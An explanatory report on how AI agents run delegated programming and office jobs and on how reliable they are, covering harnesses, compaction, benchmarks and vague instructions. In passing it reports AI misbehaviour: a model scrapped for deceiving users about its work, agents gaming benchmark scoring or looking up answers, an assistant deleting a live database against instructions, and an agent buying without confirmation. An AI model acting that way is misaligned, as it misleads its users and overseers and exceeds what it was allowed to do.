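# Delegating programming and office work to AI agents: where reliability fails and how users lose track

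## How an AI agent carries out delegated work

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to software tools. On its own, the model only produces text. Some of that text can be a "tool call", which is a request to do something such as read a file, run a command or send an email. The program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next output. The loop ends when the model makes no further tool calls. A person can therefore hand over a job of many steps in a sentence or two, do something else, and judge the outcome afterwards.

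Many of the best-known agents do programming. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, search a project's files, change them and run programs, on the user's computer or in the cloud. Newer agents do office work and personal errands. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which contains Codex technology, in July 2026. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI suggested that people start with a task they already know well, such as analysing a month-end budget variance. In September, OpenAI released Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser and keep working after the conversation ends, as Shivam reported in *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026). Dots reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Their rivals include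 Meta's Muse, Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

The number of users has grown quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. By late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million weekly users, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT as a whole, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These figures don't show how much work people delegated, since a weekly user may have delegated one job or several hundred.

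AI companies are further along in delegating programming. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer that quarter was over 45 times its 2024 average. These figures come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's filing for its share offering. Engineers there now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, but they probably cannot read 45 times as much code as before with the same care.

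### From instruction to closing report

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes what happens between the user's request and the agent's answer. Before the model produces anything, the program around it assembles a long text, the prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, any instructions the user keeps on file, and the folder in which the agent is working. The user's request comes last and may be a single line. Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project.

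The model then outputs either a tool call or a message for the user. If it is a tool call, the program performs the action, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Codex makes each request self-contained, so it includes the full history of the job. If the output is a message with no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

One example of this loop starts with the instruction "fix the failing tests", from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The model first asks the program to run all the tests, and the program adds whatever they print, including error messages, to the prompt. The model then asks to search for the source files involved and to read them. Next it requests an edit, which the program applies to the file on disk, and asks to run the tests again.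 If one still fails, the new error message goes into the prompt and the loop continues. If all pass, the model probably ends by reporting that the tests now work. Nobody specifies which files to read or in what order, and the model chooses each request based on the results so far.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an office job. The journalist Casey Newton, testing Dots, had one help with an insurance broker's form, and the agent found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents. The loop for such a job would run roughly as follows. The user asks the agent to fill in the form. The model requests a search of the connected file store for the lease, receives a list of documents, and requests the text of the most likely one. If the lease doesn't answer a question about the building, the model requests pages from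 the city's website; for a question about money, it requests the budget. Then it writes the answers into the form and sends a final message, perhaps listing the questions that only the user can answer.

The mechanics are the same in both jobs, but in the programming job, tests can reveal the model's mistakes. When a test fails, it prints an error, which goes into the prompt. If the agent copies a figure from last year's budget into the form, no error message appears, and the form looks as complete as it would with the right figure.

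The basic loop does not ensure that a job is done. It ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model then gives the user "something it believes works". Bolin points out that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it leaves on the machine, while the closing message mainly signals that the loop has ended. The user therefore receives both the work and a description of it from the same model, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

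Runs also start in different ways. In ChatGPT Work, a user can schedule a task to repeat every week or to start when an event occurs, such as an email arriving. According to The Indian Express, Dots without an assigned task do background research in the user's connected apps, but OpenAI limits them to reading during this research. Users of these products can therefore find themselves judging runs that began while they were asleep.

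### The harness and the context window

Developers call the program around the model the harness. It runs the tool calls, selects the text that goes to the model, shows the user progress and, depending on the settings, asks permission before certain actions. Different products can share a harness. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) that OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots all run on the same one, which the company has made open source. Much of how a coding agent works therefore also applies to an office agent. The two may not be equally reliable, though, since there are fewer tests to catch the office agent's errors.

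One of the harness's main tasks is to manage the limited space in the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account in one call, including the text it produces in that call. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol holds 1.05 million tokens, according to Shivam, enough for several long novels. But everything the agent reads stays in the prompt, including file contents, search results and the printed output of commands. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. At 3,500 tokens per result, 300 calls would fill this window.

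When the prompt passes a certain length, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a much shorter summary and the loop continues from there. This is called compaction. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that it may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. For example, if a user begins by asking the agent to repair the tests and leave the billing folder alone, a summary made hours later may include the repair but omit the restriction. The model then works from a prompt without the restriction, and the run looks no different from outside.

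Users cannot always check what an agent keeps when it shortens a conversation. Early versions of Codex produced a written summary when the user typed a command. The newer method runs automatically and returns a shortened list of items, one of them encrypted. Bolin says the encrypted item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. This may well serve the agent better than a plain summary, but a user cannot read the item to look for a missing instruction.

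### Subagents and the transcript

An agent can also save space in its context window by splitting the work with subagents, which are agents that it starts and instructs. Each subagent has its own context window. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, though a user can also create one with a copy of it. A subagent may read fifty files, but the main agent receives a summary instead of their contents.

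This saving comes with a loss of detail. In the insurance job, a main agent might have a subagent search the city's websites and get back one line that gives the year of construction but not the page it came from. The main agent's final report to the user would then be a summary of a summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, lists as one of the new difficulties that when several agents share a job, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, or fail to request it.

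The transcript is the full record of a run, with the agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. Claude Code writes it to a plain text file on the user's computer as it works. Because this file is separate from the context window, compaction shortens what the model receives but does not change the transcript. Users mostly see a shorter account of the run. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, a screen for managing many sessions at once, shows each session as a row with its status and last response, and opening the full transcript takes another keystroke.

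Even the full transcript shows much more about what the agent did than about why. It records actions well because each one had to pass through the harness as an explicit request. In Bolin's example of the Codex record, the model's first tool call, a command to print the README, appears in full, but the reasoning before it appears only as a short readable summary followed by an encrypted block.

### Three things a user can lose track of

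Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an agent has to keep track of its goals, its current state and its prior actions, and that current interfaces do not support this. A slightly different division helps someone judging a finished job: which actions the agent took, what state the files and accounts are now in, and why the agent did the work as it did. A user can lose track of any one of these while still knowing the other two.

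A user can understand an agent's finished work without knowing every action the agent took. For example, a user may check every answer on a finished insurance form against the lease and the budget, and understand where each figure came from. But the agent may have opened a folder of personnel files while looking for the lease, or typed the firm's details into a website that turned out to be of no use. Neither action would show on the form. Such actions hardly affect the form's accuracy, but they may matter a great deal for confidentiality.

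A user who knows every action an agent took, and why, can still be mistaken about the current state of the work. For example, an agent might edit some code and, in the same job, run a command that changes records in a company database. The user agrees with the reasoning but dislikes the result and rewinds. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so rewinding undoes the code edits. The database records stay changed, because, as Anthropic notes, checkpoints do not cover remote systems such as databases. Even without rewinding, the user's picture can become outdated if a colleague or a second agent changes the same files after the first agent has finished.

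The agent's reasons for a change are the easiest thing to lose track of without noticing, because everything the user can see may look fine. For example, an agent might make a failing test pass by raising a time limit from ten seconds to thirty. The user sees the edit, knows the current value and sees that the tests pass, but can't tell from the changed line whether the operation was legitimately slow or the longer limit hides a fault.

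The user can ask the agent about a step, but the agent generates its answer from whatever is in its context window at that point, which after a compaction may be a summary that omits the step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the question of why an agent chose a tool or changed course can be "effectively unanswerable in practice", and they cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. This is a strong claim, and it probably matters less for a three-line fix, where a competent reader can work out a justification without the agent, than for a run of several hundred steps.

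Users can check an agent's actions in the transcript, if the harness kept one. The files and accounts themselves are the authority on the resulting state, regardless of the agent's closing report. The reasons for the agent's choices have no equivalent source. A programmer who writes a change by hand usually remembers for a while why it took that form. Someone who delegated the change has no such memory, and has to rebuild the reason from the code or rely on whatever explanation the agent wrote down.

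## Deciding which jobs to hand over

Users can avoid much of this trouble by choosing which jobs to delegate. Developers publish their agents' success rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, but these rates aren't enough to make the choice. An 80% success rate is an average over the benchmark's tasks. Even a user who could tolerate one failure in five can't tell from it whether the agent can do the job at hand, whether it would succeed again next week, or whether a failure would be minor, like a misplaced comma, or serious, like a deleted database.

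### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The agent would get a 20-step job right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Better accuracy doesn't help if the jobs grow along with it. At 99% per step, a 100-step job would succeed about 37% of the time, because the expected number of errors is one in both cases. Coding agents may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, and even at 99.9% per step, only 74% of 300-step runs would be free of errors.

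Real runs differ from this arithmetic, partly because agents notice and fix some of their errors. A coding agent, for example, can correct an edit when a test fails. If an agent fixes four out of five of its mistakes, a 5% error rate per step becomes 1%, and the chance of finishing the 20-step job correctly rises from 36% to 82%. The share of mistakes an agent fixes depends heavily on the job. Office work has fewer tests to expose them, so the same agent will probably do worse there than at programming, even with the same accuracy per step.

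Errors are also not independent. An agent may get nearly every step right if it reads the request correctly, but it will get many wrong if it misreads the request at the start. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other AI models, set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so one bad setting spoiled the conclusion, however well the agent carried out the steps in between.

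### How success changes with the length of a job

If errors were independent, longer jobs would fail more often, and in software work they do. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates by how much in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes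 several times faster.

The two horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. METR has since lowered the longer figure to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A user who accepts a 50% chance of success could hand this agent more than a day's work, but one who wants an 80% chance would be limited to jobs of about an hour. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be the most useful for unattended work. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

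These measurements have fallen behind the models. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026) and described it as nearly saturated the following month (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). The last update to the time-horizon page, in May, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, Metavert found no METR horizons there for newer frontier models and put the doubling time at about 129 days. If horizons have kept growing at that pace since Opus 4.6, they would now be around 60 hours at 50% success and five hours at 80%, but METR's current tasks can't confirm either number. The longest horizons may also be overestimated. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes to be illegitimate, because the agent had satisfied the scoring without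 properly doing the job.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show which jobs the agent can do. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Delegating a job the agent always gets right carries little risk, and if someone checks the work, the user will soon find out about a job it always gets wrong. Jobs with mixed results cause the most trouble, because one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

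### Whether the agent would succeed again

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often.

| Dimension | Metric | What it captures |
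|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of one task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type of action | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
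| | Environment | How accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How accuracy holds up when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between stated confidence and result |
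| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no set rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The researchers ran 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service conversations in which the agent changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They ran each model on every task five times, then tested it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

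If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, it succeeds at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. With p = 0.7 and k = 5, these probabilities are 0.998 and 0.17. A programmer who runs a job five times and keeps an attempt that passes the tests will almost always get a working result. If a manager schedules a weekly report with the same success rate and never opens it, the chance that five reports in a row are correct is 17%.

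Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement between runs with an outcome consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This is a simplified form of 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass/fail result and 0.25 is its maximum, reached when p is 0.5. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.64, one at 70% scores 0.16, and one at 50% scores 0. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of runs also scores 0.64, because it fails consistently.

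This formula corrects the one in the preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint overestimated the variance by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, so every task with mixed results scored zero. With only five runs, the corrected score is slightly too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five coin flips often split four to one or five to zero.

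Accuracy rose steeply over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. The 15 agents on Princeton's tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

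Part of this contrast comes from the scales. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, so weak agents start high on the reliability index. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than all but four of the others. Agents may therefore have become more dependable than the index's slow rise suggests, and the separate metrics are more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate.

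Two of these measures bear directly on that decision. The first is how well an agent copes with rewording. Most models coped well with failing tools, yet many did worse when the instruction changed from, say, "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The tracker's prompt scores run from 0.76 to 0.96, where 0.76 means that the agent kept about three quarters of its original accuracy after rewording. The second is discrimination, which is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its correct results from its wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54, so asking it how sure it is would hardly help a user decide which of its results to check.

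The group keeps safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well. Newer models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a September survey, describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures benign and some catastrophic.

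The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash from Google; and Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic. They did not include any GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. Today's best agents may well be more consistent, if only because the results of an agent that succeeds nearly every time can't vary much.

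### Tests on realistic jobs

Some tests built from people's actual work do include newer models. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of their own work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff.

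In November, Hong graded six models again, including the latest ones (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The leaders' 65% in October means that their typical output met about two thirds of the criteria, not that they finished two thirds of the jobs. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October output if a person had submitted it. The third they missed may also be the hard part. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

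Before this result, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the list because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Agents could therefore be useful for a growing share of small jobs even though they failed all the remaining tasks.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on commissioned freelance work, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth a combined $144,000, about $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

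Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The update dates from 1 July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). The 16.1% in that headline is an earlier figure based on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluators could grade the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the rate is probably higher now.

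On these projects, unlike on METR's software tasks, agents did not succeed less often when the work had taken a professional longer. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the agents still can't do it, while some digital art takes a person hours and an agent minutes. Someone who delegates varied office or creative work therefore can't assume that short jobs are safer to hand over.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks from the University of California, Berkeley, tests harder work. According to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the strongest combination at launch, Codex running GPT-5.5, scored 26.2% overall. The average on the hardest tier was 2.6% across every harness and model tested, including weak ones, so the best agent may have done better. The models also tended to use the command line even in tasks that required clicking through a graphical program.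 The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reports that popular models scored below 25% overall, slightly lower than Clauday's figure for the best combination.

How much an agent appears to achieve depends heavily on what counts as success. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had agents carry out multi-step work in personnel, IT support, customer service and other business systems, and graded only the final state of the databases. Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 50% and GPT-5.5 at 47%. But Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of the 91 tasks in a knowledge-work benchmark covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. It scored 15.8% on the freelance projects, so its results range from 3% to 51% on work that an office manager might describe in similar words.

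Newer scores are just as far apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a later version of that test but only 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

Failures may also become harder to see as models improve. The Decoder reports that weaker models in the 91-task benchmark missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources. These are silent errors, which produce no failed test or error message. A user who judges agents by how often they visibly fail will therefore trust the stronger models too much.

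### Whether the benchmarks understate what agents can do

People who use agents every day often find these scores too pessimistic. The newsletter Latent.Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical work, calls the model a fully capable AI engineer that can train models, deploy and debug whole systems, and direct subagents (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that broad benchmarks choose fields by their share of the economy and so miss the ones where AI matters most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Not all results are low, either. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best models were approaching industry experts on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

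Most of these tests also leave out the help a user would normally give. Epoch's models had one attempt and could not ask questions. A report that meets 65% of the criteria fails the test, but an analyst might still rather correct it than start from scratch. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

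Good tooling alone, though, doesn't seem to close the gap. For the July results on the Remote Labor Index, the evaluators ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. They allowed up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each result like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the work, but about 84% of the best agent's projects still fell short of the professional's work.

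Human help is probably more useful, but only if the person can find the mistakes. The same team tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which overrated the newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A user who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem. To catch it, someone had to open the 3D file and know what a sound model looks like.

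Benchmarks can also overstate what agents can do. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria, and found that agents did worse on messier work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly argue that high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined. Scores can also be inflated if agents can get at the answers. The Princeton group discovered that agents on GAIA could do this, in some cases by browsing to an online copy, and had to close several such routes.

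The objection is strong when a competent person supervises the work and checking is quick. It is much weaker for scheduled or overnight jobs, where the agent's result takes effect before anyone looks at it. A higher-ranked agent also won't necessarily be better for a particular user. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that rankings change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge, and that an agent that appears better may be better only on certain tasks.

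### What makes a job suitable

No published score settles which jobs to hand over, so the user has to look at the job itself. The most important feature is probably how quickly the user can check the result. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time needs about 1.4 attempts on average to produce a good result, if each attempt has the same chance and the check is dependable. Without a check, the user receives a wrong result 30% of the time. If an agent renames 400 files by date, the user can spot a misnamed one within a minute by sorting the list, but finding a clause missing from one of 400 contract summaries means reading the contract. Retrying doesn't help with jobs that the agent always gets wrong, like a third of those in METR's GPT-5 example, but with a quick check the user at least finds this out after a few attempts.

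Reversibility matters because the average failure is a poor guide to how bad the worst could be. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a programming platform, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent, Operator, that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Users can often make a job safer by doing the last step themselves. For example, an agent can draft forty replies for the user to send, or list emails for the user to delete. The user has to spend time reading the drafts, but can fix mistakes before the replies go out.

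A job is well specified when two competent colleagues would agree on whether the result is right. "Reconcile these invoices with the bank statement and list every mismatch" passes this test, but "make the presentation more convincing" doesn't. In Epoch's October test, Fable 5.1 received many examples of the house style and still made an overcrowded chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Presumably the designer knew what to leave out, which is hard to write into an instruction.

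It also helps if the user has often done the job before. Someone who has prepared twenty month-end reports will notice an implausible total without redoing the calculation. A record of the agent's past runs on that job is useful too, but a short record is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding five times in a row. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time has about the same chance of twenty successes in a row, and 86% is still too low for a job that nobody checks.

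The record also reflects the particular model that did the work. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and a model that is better on average may fail at something its predecessor did well. After a change of model, it makes sense to repeat a few old jobs for which the user already has correct results. Success at a single edit is also weak evidence that a model can handle a long series of edits to the same documents, because errors can accumulate.

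Few jobs have all of these features, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Sketching a logo is poorly specified, but the sketches are easy to throw away, so the user can ask for ten. Issuing refunds to 300 customers is well specified but a bad job to leave unattended, because wrong amounts are hard to take back and were the most common violation on τ-bench. The insurance form from the previous section falls in between, because a wrong answer could affect a later claim, but the user can check each answer before submitting the form. An agent can reasonably fill it in, as long as the user checks and submits it.

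## Writing the instructions

Even a careful request leaves some questions open, and the agent has to answer them to do the work. Thariq Shihipar explains in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Claude answers them with its best guess of what he wants, and that longer jobs involve more guesses.

People delegate largely so that they don't have to make every choice themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This causes problems when the agent makes a choice that the user would have cared about.

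### What one vague request leaves open

Suppose a sales manager types, "Send the team a summary of our top customers last quarter, using the latest data." *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately incomplete tasks, sorts missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context, and the manager's request has gaps in all four.

| Type of gap | What the request leaves open | Some reasonable readings |
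|---|---|---|
| Goal | Form of the summary | A short list, or two pages with commentary |
| Constraint | What makes a customer "top" | Revenue, profit or number of orders |
| Constraint | How many customers | Five, ten or fifty |
| Constraint | Which quarter | Calendar or fiscal |
| Constraint | Whether refunds count | Gross or net sales |
| Input | Which data is "latest" | The live database, or last month's checked export |
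| Context | Which team | The manager's own staff, or the whole department |
| Context | How to send it | Email or chat |

If the agent has an independent 90% chance of guessing each of these eight correctly, it has a 43% chance of getting them all right (0.9^8). The request also doesn't state any limits, such as whether the manager wants to see the summary before it goes out.

The manager can't tell from the result that the agent guessed wrong. A ranking by number of orders looks just like a ranking by revenue, and no test fails. The transcript contains the database query that sorted the customers, but doesn't mark the sorting criterion as a choice. The manager may find out only when a colleague asks why the biggest account is missing.

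### When agents guess and when they ask

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of vague instructions separately from that of task difficulty. It took 69 routine operations on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code, and wrote each instruction in 32 versions, from fully explicit to very vague. The agents worked without permission prompts. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did the right thing and nothing more. At the vaguest level, where a phrase like "the old one" could refer to several objects, only 8.6% did, and 75.1% changed a wrong object. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

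Agents asked a clarifying question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. The models tested were small or older, so today's best agents may guess less.

Newer models still seldom ask about missing instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. In three of the harnesses, agents asked in only about a tenth of the runs with incomplete instructions. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs finished the job within the rules. When the researchers left out the goal, only 13.8% of runs finished at all. When they left out the restrictions, 77.5% finished, but every one of those broke a restriction. This is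 partly due to the test's design, because the agents could use forbidden tools and had no way to know they were forbidden. Still, it suggests that users miss this kind of error because the work comes back finished.

Huang and colleagues also estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing. A missing goal gives an agent an obvious reason to stop and ask, but an agent that doesn't know a restriction exists can't ask about it, so the user has to state it without being asked.

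### What a question is worth

Letting an agent ask clarifying questions can help a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client with no set limit, and then had to build the software without further help.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full brief from the start |
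|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss caused by missing information, and the full brief still gave far better results. The test conditions also favoured asking, because the researchers told the agents to clarify important details and the simulated client had the complete requirements. A real client may not know the answer, or may recognise it only after seeing a wrong result.

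When an agent gets missing information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the information at set points in the run and counted a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. On one set of short tasks with a missing goal, agents passed 40% without help and 78% when they got the answer a tenth of the way through. Getting it halfway through raised the pass rate only to 44%, and getting it later made no difference. Answers about which data to use also lost most of their value early. Yet when agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are about a year old.

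Asking questions also has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues list the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too much. They argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. For example, if a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess means an hour of rework, guessing leads to 12 minutes of rework on average, so a question that takes five minutes is worthwhile. At a 5% chance, the average is three minutes and the agent should carry on. For an overnight job, the delay may be the largest drawback, since one question at midnight can hold up the work until morning.

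An agent that asks the user more questions doesn't always produce a better result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about programming tasks only when the answers affect the outcome and the user can provide them. It matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

### How much detail to give

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends precise instructions that name files, mention constraints and point to examples, so that users have to make fewer corrections. But in an interview covered in Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, says that experienced engineers often over-specify, trying to make the model do a task exactly as they would. He would rather give the agent a hard task and a way to verify its work.

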